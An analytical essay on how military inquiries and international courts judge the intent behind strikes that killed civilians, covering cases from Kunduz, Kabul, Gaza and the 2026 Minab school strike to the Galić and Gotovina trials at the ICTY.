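Military investigators have evidence that outsiders lack. In the rocket store case, they could read the worksheet that forecast eight deaths, check whether the small bomb was available, and watch the aircraft's video. They could also read the radio and chat logs, which are especially useful because they record what people said before they knew the outcome. If the officer had told a colleague that the neighbours would learn their lesson, the logs might include that remark.

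Outsiders mostly have to judge a strike by the damage. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) examined the strike on the school in the Iranian town of Minab using 14 videos and photographs of the immediate aftermath and about 40 public satellite images. Its researchers could not safely interview witnesses because Iran had shut down the internet. They established that a wall separated the school from the military compound next door, and that the weapons had hit separate buildings too accurately to have gone astray. They could not tell from the images what the planners thought the school building was.

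An army controls most of the evidence about its own intentions and has an interest in what that evidence shows. Its investigators also tend to know much less than outsiders about the people in the area it struck.

### The fuel tankers near Kunduz

In September 2009, Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank a few kilometres from a German base near Kunduz. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, called in American jets to bomb the tankers that night. Villagers had gone to the sandbank to collect fuel, and estimates of the number killed go as high as 142.

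Klein said he had believed that everyone there was an insurgent. An Afghan informant had told the Germans so by telephone, and Klein had his staff check with him repeatedly before giving the order. The jets' infrared cameras showed people around the tankers but not who they were. But Klein had refused the pilots' offer to fly low over the crowd first to scatter it. His air controller had also told the pilots that friendly troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue.

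Germany's federal prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. German law punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker is certain it will cause excessive harm, and the prosecutor accepted that Klein had not expected civilian deaths at all. Ordinary murder requires less certainty, but the prosecutor rejected that charge too, because she considered the strike lawful on the information Klein had and thought he had no other practicable way to check it in time. A disciplinary inquiry found no misconduct, and Klein later became a general. Germany paid the families of about a hundred victims $5,000 each without admitting liability.

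Abdul Hanan, who lost two young sons in the bombing, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. The right to life in the European Convention includes a duty to investigate killings effectively, and the court reviewed the investigation, not the bombing itself. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), its Grand Chamber unanimously found no violation. The judges reasoned that Klein's criminal liability depended mainly on what he believed when he gave the order, so an exact count of the dead would not have changed the prosecutor's conclusion. They also noted that the prosecutor could test Klein's account against recordings and images from that night.

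This reasoning fits the charge, but it leaves survivors with little to contribute. If a villager testifies that children were on the sandbank, Klein can agree and say he did not know. Such testimony matters more to whether he should have known, for instance if it shows that families had been walking to the river for hours before the bombs fell.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Six years later, an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz that Ohlin wrote about, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, told a Senate committee that the strike was a mistake. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article on such cases, opens with his testimony.

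The military investigators found that Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban held. The gunship had taken off early, before the crew received the list of protected sites that included the hospital. It then moved away to avoid a suspected missile, and from its new position its targeting system pointed at an empty field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the wrong one. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and its staff telephoned officials during the attack.

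The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict as well as their rules of engagement. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional, and that the label is typically reserved for intentional acts. His reasoning excludes reckless attacks, but lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative sanctions such as reprimands and removal from command, and none faced criminal charges. MSF considered this response out of proportion to the 42 deaths and kept asking for an independent investigation.

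The military's account is believable because an army inventing an excuse would be unlikely to include so many of its own failures. It also shows that a lack of intent does little to settle how a strike should be judged. The commanders did not want to hit a hospital, but they sent a crew out without the list of protected sites, which was the simplest way to avoid hitting one.

### A car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the heavy containers he and his colleagues had loaded into the car probably held water. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

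General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike righteous. The Pentagon acknowledged the error on 17 September, after the New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought that someone watching live could easily have missed the child.

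Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts had expected a bomber, so they saw an ordinary delivery as suspicious. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the analysts' interpretation. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, treats cognitive bias as a matter for the law of armed conflict, because poor analysis affects the identification of targets, the proportionality assessment and precautions. A biased analyst may be sincere, so his bias counts against a finding of intent, but it also makes it more important that somebody else checks his work.

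### Thirteen hundred assessments

The Kabul strike was unusual because reporters could reach the house within hours. In December 2021 the New York Times published a study of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. The military accepted 216 of the allegations as credible. Its investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two.

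The Times's reporting suggested that these habits affected the results. According to the Pentagon's assessments, misidentification played a part in 4% of the credible cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of the strikes and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The two sets of cases differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

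Still, there is good reason to expect staff working from video to undercount misidentification. If they mistake a family for fighters and bomb the house, they later watch a recording of a building collapsing on the people they meant to kill, and they see no sign of their mistake. A bystander who walks into the picture at the last second is much easier to notice. An assessment that relies on the attacker's own evidence is therefore better at finding deaths he failed to foresee than people he misidentified.

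### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones in Gaza struck three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, one after another. They killed seven aid workers. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israeli forces had hit innocent people unintentionally.

Within days, the fact-finding body of Israel's general staff reported that the drone team thought it had seen a gunman on an aid lorry, and concluded that Hamas fighters had then left a warehouse in the charity's cars. One team member mistook a bag for a rifle. The charity had coordinated its route with the army, but the plan had not reached the officers who ordered the strikes. The drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logos on the cars in the dark.

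The investigators accepted that the officers believed they were attacking Hamas. They also found that the strikes on the second and third cars broke the army's operating procedures, regardless of what the officers believed about the first. The army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three more senior commanders. World Central Kitchen called for an independent investigation. Australia, which had lost a citizen in the strikes, sent a retired air chief marshal, Mark Binskin, to review the Israeli inquiry. He watched the drone footage and concluded that the army had not knowingly or deliberately attacked the charity.

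The officers had several minutes to reconsider as survivors of the first strike moved to another car. Because there were three separate strikes, investigators can examine more than one decision and see how the attackers responded when the people they were chasing behaved as if they had been hit by mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. Officials have said that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* puts the death toll at 168. The same attack hit 12 buildings in the neighbouring naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military.

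The school had once been part of that compound. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field, and lost its watchtowers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. Officers at Centcom reportedly took its coordinates from that listing without checking them against recent images.

Some American analysts had noticed the change. One logged remarks about it as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. So the US government had the information, but the people who chose the target may not have. This matters a great deal for criminal liability, which requires a particular person who both directed the attack and knew, or at least suspected, that the building was a school. It matters much less for the responsibility of the United States as a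 state, since the analyst and the targeting officers all worked for it.

#### How the error got through

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times about several missed chances. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. But the school was a fixed building and the United States chose the date of the attack, so its planners have a much weaker claim that checking wasn't feasible than a platoon under fire would have.

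Centcom was using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had previously taken hours. Some of them expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

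An earlier internal account had attributed the misidentification to human error, not technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions this distinction, because the technology shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions. An out-of-date entry that might look doubtful in an old database can look already checked on a modern display that combines 150 sources. A further question is who answers for a target that software has helped to select. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that, since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies.

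The Pentagon also had far fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Pete Hegseth then cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them.

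Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory. It would have included mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating how many civilians were present. It is unclear whether this would have exposed the error, but a reviewer using a recent image would have had a fair chance of noticing a painted playground.

#### What officials said about intent

President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike on the school, but Iran has no Tomahawks. Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not deliberately target a school. In September a senior official told the Los Angeles Times, "The United States does not target civilians."

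The statement is true in the sense that, if the published accounts are right, nobody knew children were in the building or chose it for that reason. It is false in the sense that the missiles were aimed at that building and the people inside were civilians. The denial addresses the accusation of deliberate murder, but not the accusation most lawyers have made, that the planners failed to find out who they were about to kill.

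The military's internal inquiry into the Minab school strike had a similar premise. It has some independence because, according to the American legal website Lawfare, a general from outside the chain of command leads it. But Lawfare also quotes an unnamed official as saying the inquiry would establish "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". If the official described its task correctly, the military had decided that the strike was a mistake before the investigation was complete. Investigators who assume a mistake have less reason to search the logs for anyone who suspected the truth. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) cites a report that the military later raised the inquiry to a 15-6 investigation, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions.

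#### The UN mission's finding

In a report published on 17 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61), the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile or in a strike on something else. The mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States had directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

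The mission therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. The mission said the United States had not answered its requests for information.

It also reported that the Americans had acted on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This differs from the simpler explanation that the site had an outdated label in a database. If the report is true, someone had recently considered who was in the building, which makes it harder to understand how everyone missed that it was a school.

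Some of the report's critics do not support the strike. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission proved that Iran's government committed crimes against humanity against its own people, but could have said more to make its case against the United States convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes the report more bluntly, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

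The mission found the attack indiscriminate, which is a strange word for an attack that used an accurate weapon against one selected building that the planners apparently thought was a military objective. The label makes more sense if someone who does not care whether a building is military is not really directing his attack at a military objective. But this is close to treating recklessness as a kind of aim, which many lawyers reject.

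It is also hard to prove that anybody was aware of the risk. Satellite images show that the planners could have found the school, but not that they suspected it was there. They surely knew, though, that target databases contain old entries. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after planners relied on an outdated map.

The significance of that general knowledge depends on whether one looks at a single strike or the whole campaign. Suppose 1% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong. The chance that any particular building is a mistake is small, and an officer who approves one strike may reasonably think the risk is not substantial. But the list should contain about ten mistakes, and someone who approves all 1,000 strikes without further checks can be practically certain that some will hit the wrong place, even without knowing which. The case for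 recklessness may therefore be stronger against the people who set the pace and removed the checks than against the officer who handled Minab, but those people are further from any decision to attack a particular building.

The mission also found that a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day was a war crime. Rona describes the finding as one of disproportionate harm from a weapon that spreads fragments over a wide area. Centcom has denied launching any strikes on the city that day.

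#### Who could face charges

Lawyers who agree that the planners failed to take precautions still disagree about what the failure proves. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that skipping precautions is not in itself a war crime, but treats a gross failure as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It argues that this failure was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that the targeting officers could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. Amnesty International was more cautious. It said that the attackers were grossly negligent if they did not realise the building was a school. If they knew a school stood beside the compound and attacked without precautions such as waiting until night, it said, they acted recklessly and the strike should be investigated as a war crime.

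According to Just Security, an error caused by stale data falls well short of intentionally attacking a civilian object. It also doubts that prosecutors could use command responsibility, under which a superior answers for his subordinates' crimes, because a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. The doubt is still justified, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and there is no crime if nobody in the chain had the required state of mind.

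On this analysis, the more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code, although the name of that charge would not mention the children. Prosecutors would only have to prove that a particular person had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and culpably failed to carry it out. The charge covers only uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian official who ordered the staff cuts or a contractor who maintained the software.

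Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also separate the legality of the strike from accountability for it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published in November, examines the available evidence to determine whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* takes up American accountability. Separating the two questions is useful because there is strong public evidence that US forces failed to verify the target, but almost none against any named person.

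The Pentagon's report might supply that evidence. In late September 2026 the Pentagon had still not released it, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had promised Congress transparency in May, but it was unclear how much the public would see.

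Families of the victims have sued the US government in Tehran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that their lawyers produced enrolment records for 403 pupils and that the defendants did not appear. The court is unlikely to persuade many people outside Iran, because it is hearing an undefended case against Iran's wartime enemy. It also cannot make the Pentagon produce its logs.

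Other strikes may never get an inquiry. After a US attack killed five civilians around a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak on 1 September, Vice President JD Vance said the government would investigate. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no indication of an investigation.

### Honest errors and convenient ones

The attackers in these cases gave similar accounts of what they were aiming at, and no inquiry by their own side disproved those accounts. Once investigators accept that a mistake was sincere, the charge of intentionally attacking civilians usually fails. The remaining question is whether the attackers took the precautions that would have exposed the mistake.

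| Strike | What the attackers believed they were hitting | What might have corrected them | Known consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | Insurgents | A low pass to scatter the crowd | No punishment |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | A Taliban-held building | The list of protected sites | 16 administrative sanctions |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | A bomber | Someone assigned to challenge the analysts | No punishment |
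| Aid convoy in Gaza, 2024 | Hamas gunmen | The route the charity had coordinated | Two dismissals, three reprimands |
| School in Minab, 2026 | A Revolutionary Guard building | A recent image or the analyst's remarks | None public by late September 2026 |

Sincerity is a weak test, because people can sincerely believe something they have deliberately avoided checking. An officer who cancels a drone flight for fear of what it might show may genuinely believe, by the time he orders the strike, that the flats above the rockets are empty. If he is wrong, his error is convenient for him, unlike an ordinary misreading of a dark video.

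Investigators can tell the two apart better by looking at what the attacker did than by asking what he believed. They can start with how easy it would have been to check the target. Klein thought the tankers might move within hours, whereas the school in Minab had been a school for about a decade. The easier the check would have been, the more the failure to make it needs explaining, although laziness and overwork explain many such failures.

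It also matters how close the contrary information came to the decision-maker. Remarks in an unconnected system suggest bad organisation. If the targeting officer had received an email about a playground and not opened the attachment, that would suggest something worse. Investigators should also ask why the systems were unconnected, and whether anyone was refused money to connect them.

Attacks with several strikes offer another way to judge intent. The second missile at Minab reportedly hit a prayer room where the principal had moved children after the first strike. Just Security says investigators must establish whether anyone saw the result of the first strike before the other missiles were launched, or whether all the missiles followed a programme that nobody could or did reconsider. Someone who has made an honest mistake will normally stop when he learns of it, but later hits are not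 evidence of his intentions if the missiles were already in the air.

A review of proposed targets should change some decisions. If lawyers and analysts examined 1,000 targets and removed 40, they were probably looking for errors. If they removed none, either the list was very good or the review was a formality. An army can easily count the targets it rejected, but outsiders see only the strikes that went ahead.

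How an armed force responds to one mistake affects how its next one is judged. The Kabul strike led the Pentagon to create teams that might have caught a similar error. It later dismantled them, which makes it harder to call the Minab school strike bad luck, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted a school destroyed. Spreading responsibility among many people makes each of them easier to clear of blame. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), whose author helped draft the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, argues that spreading it this way is also a risk factor, because it weakens each person's incentive to avoid mistakes.

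*"Mistakes" in War* proposes both systemic reforms and legal responsibility for recklessness, which would let courts hold people liable for knowingly running the risk. The reforms are for cases in which the analyst who noticed the playground didn't choose the target, the officer who chose it hadn't seen the analyst's remarks, and the officials who cut the review teams had perhaps never heard of Minab.

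## How courts infer what an attacker intended

Judges in a criminal court usually have less evidence than military investigators, who can ask an officer what he was aiming at and check his answer against the logs. Commanders seldom admit that they meant to hit civilians or put such an order in writing, and the army may not want to share its records. Judges therefore have to infer the aim of an attack from what the attackers did.

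When judges in international criminal courts infer what an attacker intended, they must acquit if the evidence also supports a reasonable conclusion consistent with innocence, even if they think guilt more likely. In practice, they consider the innocent explanations for a civilian's death and ask whether the evidence rules each of them out.

### The indicators

The fullest example is the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges considered three innocent explanations for each incident: the Bosnian government's own troops had fired, a stray bullet had hit the victim, or the gunman had mistaken the victim for a fighter. They tested these explanations by looking at distances, visibility, any fighting or military facilities nearby, and the victim's age,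 sex, clothing and activity. Judges have also inferred intent from the accuracy of the weapons, repeated attacks, and commanders' orders, threats and responses to complaints.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and visibility | Whether the attacker could see whom he was shooting at | Whether he looked carefully |
| Victims' clothing and activity | Whether they looked like civilians | Whether local fighters dressed the same way |
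| Accuracy of the weapon | Whether a miss could explain the hit | What the gunner was aiming at, if the weapon is inaccurate |
| Repetition | That the hits were probably not accidents | Whether the attackers kept making the same mistake |
| No military target nearby | That there was nothing lawful to aim at | Whether a vehicle or patrol had just passed |
| Orders | What a commander told his troops to do | Whether he said something different in private |
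| Warnings and threats | A warning that lets people leave suggests a wish to spare them, while a threat to hit them announces the opposite | Whether anyone could act on the warning, or meant the threat |
| Response to complaints | Whether a commander knew and let the attacks continue | Whether he wanted them or merely tolerated them |

The most revealing evidence from Sarajevo showed gunners responding to what civilians did. A UN observer, Jeremy Hermer, described a machine-gun that fired whenever somebody tried to cross the road known as Sniper Alley. "When nobody was moving, the gun wasn't firing," he told the court. Another witness saw shelling set a factory alight, stop, and start again as soon as the firemen arrived. In March 1994 a senior Bosnian Serb general threatened to target the city's trams and their passengers if the trams kept running. They did, and Bosnian Serb forces fired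 on them.

### A woman fetching water

Extracts from the judgment in the ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* describe the death of Munira Zametica, 48, who went to the Dobrinja river for water on the afternoon of 11 July 1993. There had been sniping all day, and she sheltered under a bridge with several other people before going out to the bank. A bullet hit her as she filled her bucket. Her 16-year-old daughter saw more bullets strike the water near her mother, who was lying in the river. Zametica died later that afternoon.

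The defence argued that nobody could see the river from Bosnian Serb positions, that government soldiers were fighting from the bridge, and that a stray bullet had hit her. The judges rejected this account in several steps:

1. Witnesses said that the shots came from an Orthodox church, and others confirmed that Galić's corps had firing positions there.
2. Government soldiers reached the bridge only after she had been shot, and only then returned fire, so there was no battle at the bridge for a bullet to stray from.
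3. She was wearing civilian clothes and collecting water at a place where civilians often did so.
4. The gunman was about 1,100 metres away. With a good optical sight he could have seen that she was a civilian. Without one, he was reckless to ignore the possibility.
5. He kept firing towards her, which stopped anyone from rescuing her.

They accepted that a shot from 1,100 metres is less likely to hit, but still concluded that he had deliberately attacked her, since a gunman can aim at someone he will probably miss.

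The last step is the strongest reason to rule out a stray bullet, because several bullets are unlikely to stray into the same few metres of river. The fourth step is more open to challenge. It requires no evidence of the gunman's equipment only because the ICTY accepted recklessness as enough for a "wilful" attack. At the ICC, where a gunman must know that his victim is a civilian, the prosecution would have had to prove that he could see her clearly or that he knew who used the riverbank. Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia, who dissented from much of the judgment, noted that there was very little evidence that Galić's corps used specialised sniper rifles.

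### A football match

Shelling is harder to interpret, because a gunner several kilometres away may not see the people he hits. On 1 June 1993, residents of the suburb of Dobrinja held a football tournament in a car park. They chose the place because blocks of flats on three sides and a hill on the fourth hid it from Bosnian Serb positions. About 200 people were watching when two shells landed, killing more than ten and injuring about 100.

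Some of the spectators were government soldiers. The judges found no evidence that the gunners, who couldn't see the crowd, knew about the match, so they could not conclude that the gunners had aimed at it. The majority considered both possibilities. If the gunners did not know about the match, they had unlawfully fired two shells into a residential area without checking what was there. If they did know, and were aiming at the soldiers, they should have expected excessive harm to the civilians, including many children. The attack was unlawful in either case, so the judges did not have to decide whether the gunners knew.

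This reasoning works only if there was no other military target nearby that the gunners might have aimed at and missed. The majority relied partly on evidence that Bosnian Serb forces often shelled the neighbourhood, and called the attack an example of indiscriminate shelling.

The majority went further in the case of the mortar shell that killed more than 60 people in Sarajevo's Markale market on 5 February 1994, finding that the gunners had fired at the market on purpose. A single shell can hit a market from a great distance if the crew already knows the range, and ten to twelve shells had landed around Markale in the previous four months. The market was crowded and had no military use. Nieto-Navia was not satisfied that the shell had come from the Bosnian Serb side, which had to be established before the court could infer what Galić's gunners intended. Both armies had mortars of that size,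 and a UN team had found the physical evidence insufficient.

### From single attacks to a campaign of terror

The indictment listed a few incidents as examples, and the majority accepted that 24 sniping attacks and five shellings over two years could not amount to a campaign, so it relied on general evidence about life in the city to decide whether the incidents were typical. Residents collected wood at night or in fog and buried their dead after dark. These habits are good evidence about the gunners' aim, because darkness protects people from gunners who pick their targets by sight but does little against stray or random fire.

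Nieto-Navia drew the opposite conclusion from the casualty figures. The prosecution's experts counted at least 1,399 civilians killed in 23 months, in a city of about 340,000 people, including some 45,000 government soldiers. The monthly toll fell from 105 in late 1992 to about 28 in the first half of 1994. He argued that a competent army trying to kill civilians for 23 months would have killed many more.

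His argument would be strong if Galić had been charged with trying to wipe out the population. But the majority agreed that the attacks were not intense enough for that, and found that their purpose was to spread terror. An army can frighten a whole city by killing a few people a day if nobody can predict who will be next. General Francis Briquemont, who commanded UN forces in Bosnia, described a tactic of hitting a target while deliberately not neutralising it, which makes more sense as a way to frighten people than to kill them.

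The majority then had to connect the campaign to Galić. No witness had heard him order attacks on civilians, and the prosecution had no written order, but it had evidence that he controlled his troops closely. UN officers had seen his corps coordinate its attacks and implement ceasefires quickly, which suggested that the command controlled the sniping and shelling. Galić had received repeated complaints about attacks on civilians, yet the attacks continued for 23 months. The majority inferred from this evidence that he had ordered the attacks and intended to spread terror.

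In dissent, Judge Nieto-Navia objected that failing to stop a crime is not the same as ordering it. Galić had told his troops in writing to respect the Geneva Conventions and had opened at least two investigations. Nieto-Navia would have convicted him of unlawful attacks as a superior who had failed to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. His objection to inferring an order from silence alone is fair, but the ceasefires strengthen the majority's case, because a commander who can stop the firing when he wants to has a harder time explaining why it otherwise continued.

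In December 2003 the trial judges sentenced Galić to 20 years in prison. In November 2006 the appeal judges upheld the conviction and, by majority, raised the sentence to life. They held that judges can infer an intent to spread terror from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the attacks. They also held that terror must be the principal aim but need not be the only one. One of them, Wolfgang Schomburg, thought that spreading terror was not yet a separate crime under customary law in the early 1990s, and would have convicted Galić of attacking civilians instead.

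### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

The trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina tested how much judges can infer from artillery fire when they know little about individual victims. In August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, a region held by Croatian Serbs. Gotovina's artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac, and many Serb civilians fled. The prosecution argued that Croatian leaders had planned to drive them out, partly through unlawful shelling.

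The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners were aiming at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves. They measured the distance from each known impact to the nearest target they considered lawful. They treated a shell that landed within 200 metres as aimed at that target, and counted one that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

The judges knew where only a small share of the shells had landed. *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* (Ariav 2015) reports that the trial court found that at least 900 shells were fired at Knin, 150 each at Benkovac and Gračac, and five at Obrovac. The trial established where 154 of these roughly 1,200 shells landed. Geoffrey Corn, an expert witness for the defence, counted about 57 that had landed more than 200 metres from any target the judges had identified, leaving about 97 within that limit.

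These 57 shells are about 37% of the known impacts but less than 5% of all the shells fired. Neither percentage shows how accurate the shelling was. Using the higher figure means assuming that the known impacts were typical, and using the lower one means counting more than 1,000 shells as accurate although nobody knows where they landed.

The judges also had an order of 2 August 1995 in which Gotovina told his forces to put the four towns "under artillery fire". This could mean shelling the towns as a whole or shelling military targets already identified in them. Some artillery reports suggested that units had fired in the general direction of a town, and witnesses in Knin thought the shelling was indiscriminate. But there was also evidence that Gotovina had told a meeting that the artillery must be as precise as possible because ammunition was short. The trial judges rejected the reading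 that the order covered just military targets because so many shells had landed far from lawful targets.

In April 2011 the judges convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač, who had commanded Croatia's special police, and sentenced them to 24 and 18 years respectively. They found that unlawful shelling had caused the deportation of about 20,000 people from the four towns. They treated the shelling as central to a joint criminal enterprise, meaning a common plan to remove the Krajina's Serb population through crimes.

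### Where the 200 metres came from

In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (2012) reviewed what three witnesses had said about accuracy:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, gave figures for a comparable gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. The gun itself could cause variations of up to 55 metres in range. Factors such as muzzle velocity, wind, and air temperature and density could each add between 18 and 60 metres.
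- Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery, put the error of a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres at about 70 to 75 metres in distance and 15 metres to the side.
- Andrew Leslie, an artillery officer who had served with the UN in Knin, said that landing within 400 metres of the target with the first shot would be acceptable.

None of them mentioned 200 metres, and the trial judges did not explain how they had arrived at the figure. They also used the same limit for every town, although the distances from which the guns fired varied by as much as eight kilometres. The rocket launchers used against Knin were less accurate than the guns, but the limit made no allowance for this. The ICTY's *Judgement Summary* records that the appeal judges unanimously found the standard wrong.

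The prosecution had defended 200 metres as generous to Gotovina. It was more than Rajčić's estimate, but whether it was generous on Konings's evidence is less clear. If his figures are typical errors and the four external factors he named vary independently, then combining them with the gun's own 55 metres gives a typical error in range of between about 66 and 132 metres. With a typical error of 132 metres, it would not be surprising for carefully aimed shells to miss by more than 200 metres. Konings also said that errors grow with distance, and the guns that shelled Knin were firing from nearly twice as far as his.

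### How the assumed error changes the inference

Suppose every gunner aimed at a lawful target and the shells scattered around it in a bell curve, equally in all directions. The following figures show how many of 154 shells would land outside each limit.

| Typical error in each direction | Expected beyond 200 m | Expected beyond 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Fewer than 1 | Practically none |
| 100 m | 21 | Fewer than 1 |
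| 140 m | 56 | 3 |
| 180 m | 83 | 13 |
| *Defence's counts of actual impacts* | *57* | *13* |

If the gunners' typical error was 60 metres, 57 impacts beyond the limit would be very strong evidence that they were not aiming at those targets. If it was 140 metres, we would expect about 57 impacts beyond the limit even if they had aimed every shell lawfully. The trial judges' inference therefore depended on the size of the typical error, which the prosecution had not proved.

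The last row includes a claim by Gotovina's lawyers, which the prosecution did not rebut, that only 13 impacts fell outside a 400-metre limit. Even if that is correct, it does not fully exonerate the gunners, because an error of 140 metres accounts for the 57 impacts beyond 200 metres but for only three of the 13 beyond 400. The prosecution also said that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any identified target, which an error of 140 metres would almost never produce. This model simplifies real artillery fire, in which shells scatter more in range than to the side and one wrong estimate of the wind can push a whole salvo off target. But the furthest impacts still needed some explanation other than a 140-metre error.

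A wider limit protects gunners who aimed lawfully and missed, but it also makes random shelling look more like aimed fire, because doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area. In a town of four square kilometres with five well-separated military targets, circles with a radius of 200 metres around the targets would cover about 16% of the town, and circles with a radius of 400 metres would cover about 63%. If gunners fired at random into this town, about 84% of their shells would land outside the smaller circles but only about 37% outside the larger ones.

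### The acquittal and its critics

All five appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard, but they split three to two on what to conclude from that. The majority held that without a reliable margin of error, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. It added that the most distant impacts in Knin might have come from fire at moving vehicles. Artillery had hit a police car there, and military trucks and tanks had passed through the town.

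The majority then found the remaining evidence too weak. The order was ambiguous, the artillery reports were incomplete and partly in code, and many witnesses had little artillery training. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting quotes the majority's conclusion that "no reasonable trial chamber" could have found the shelling unlawful beyond reasonable doubt. Because the finding of a criminal plan depended on unlawful shelling, the majority reversed that finding too. The International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* records that the judges acquitted both men of all charges in November 2012.

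Judge Carmel Agius, one of the two dissenters, accused the majority of assessing pieces of evidence separately instead of together. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač* makes the same criticism and adds that, once the majority had rejected the standard, it should have examined the impact evidence afresh.

Pieces of evidence that are weak alone can be strong together. Suppose four pieces of evidence are each twice as likely if the shelling was indiscriminate as if it was lawful. Together they are 16 times as likely. This calculation works only if the pieces are independent, and in Gotovina's case they partly weren't, because the trial judges had used the impacts to interpret the order and the artillery reports. The majority was right not to count that interpretation as separate support. But it could still have asked whether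 the ambiguous order, the reports of imprecise firing and the most distant impacts would have been likely together if the gunners had aimed only at military targets.

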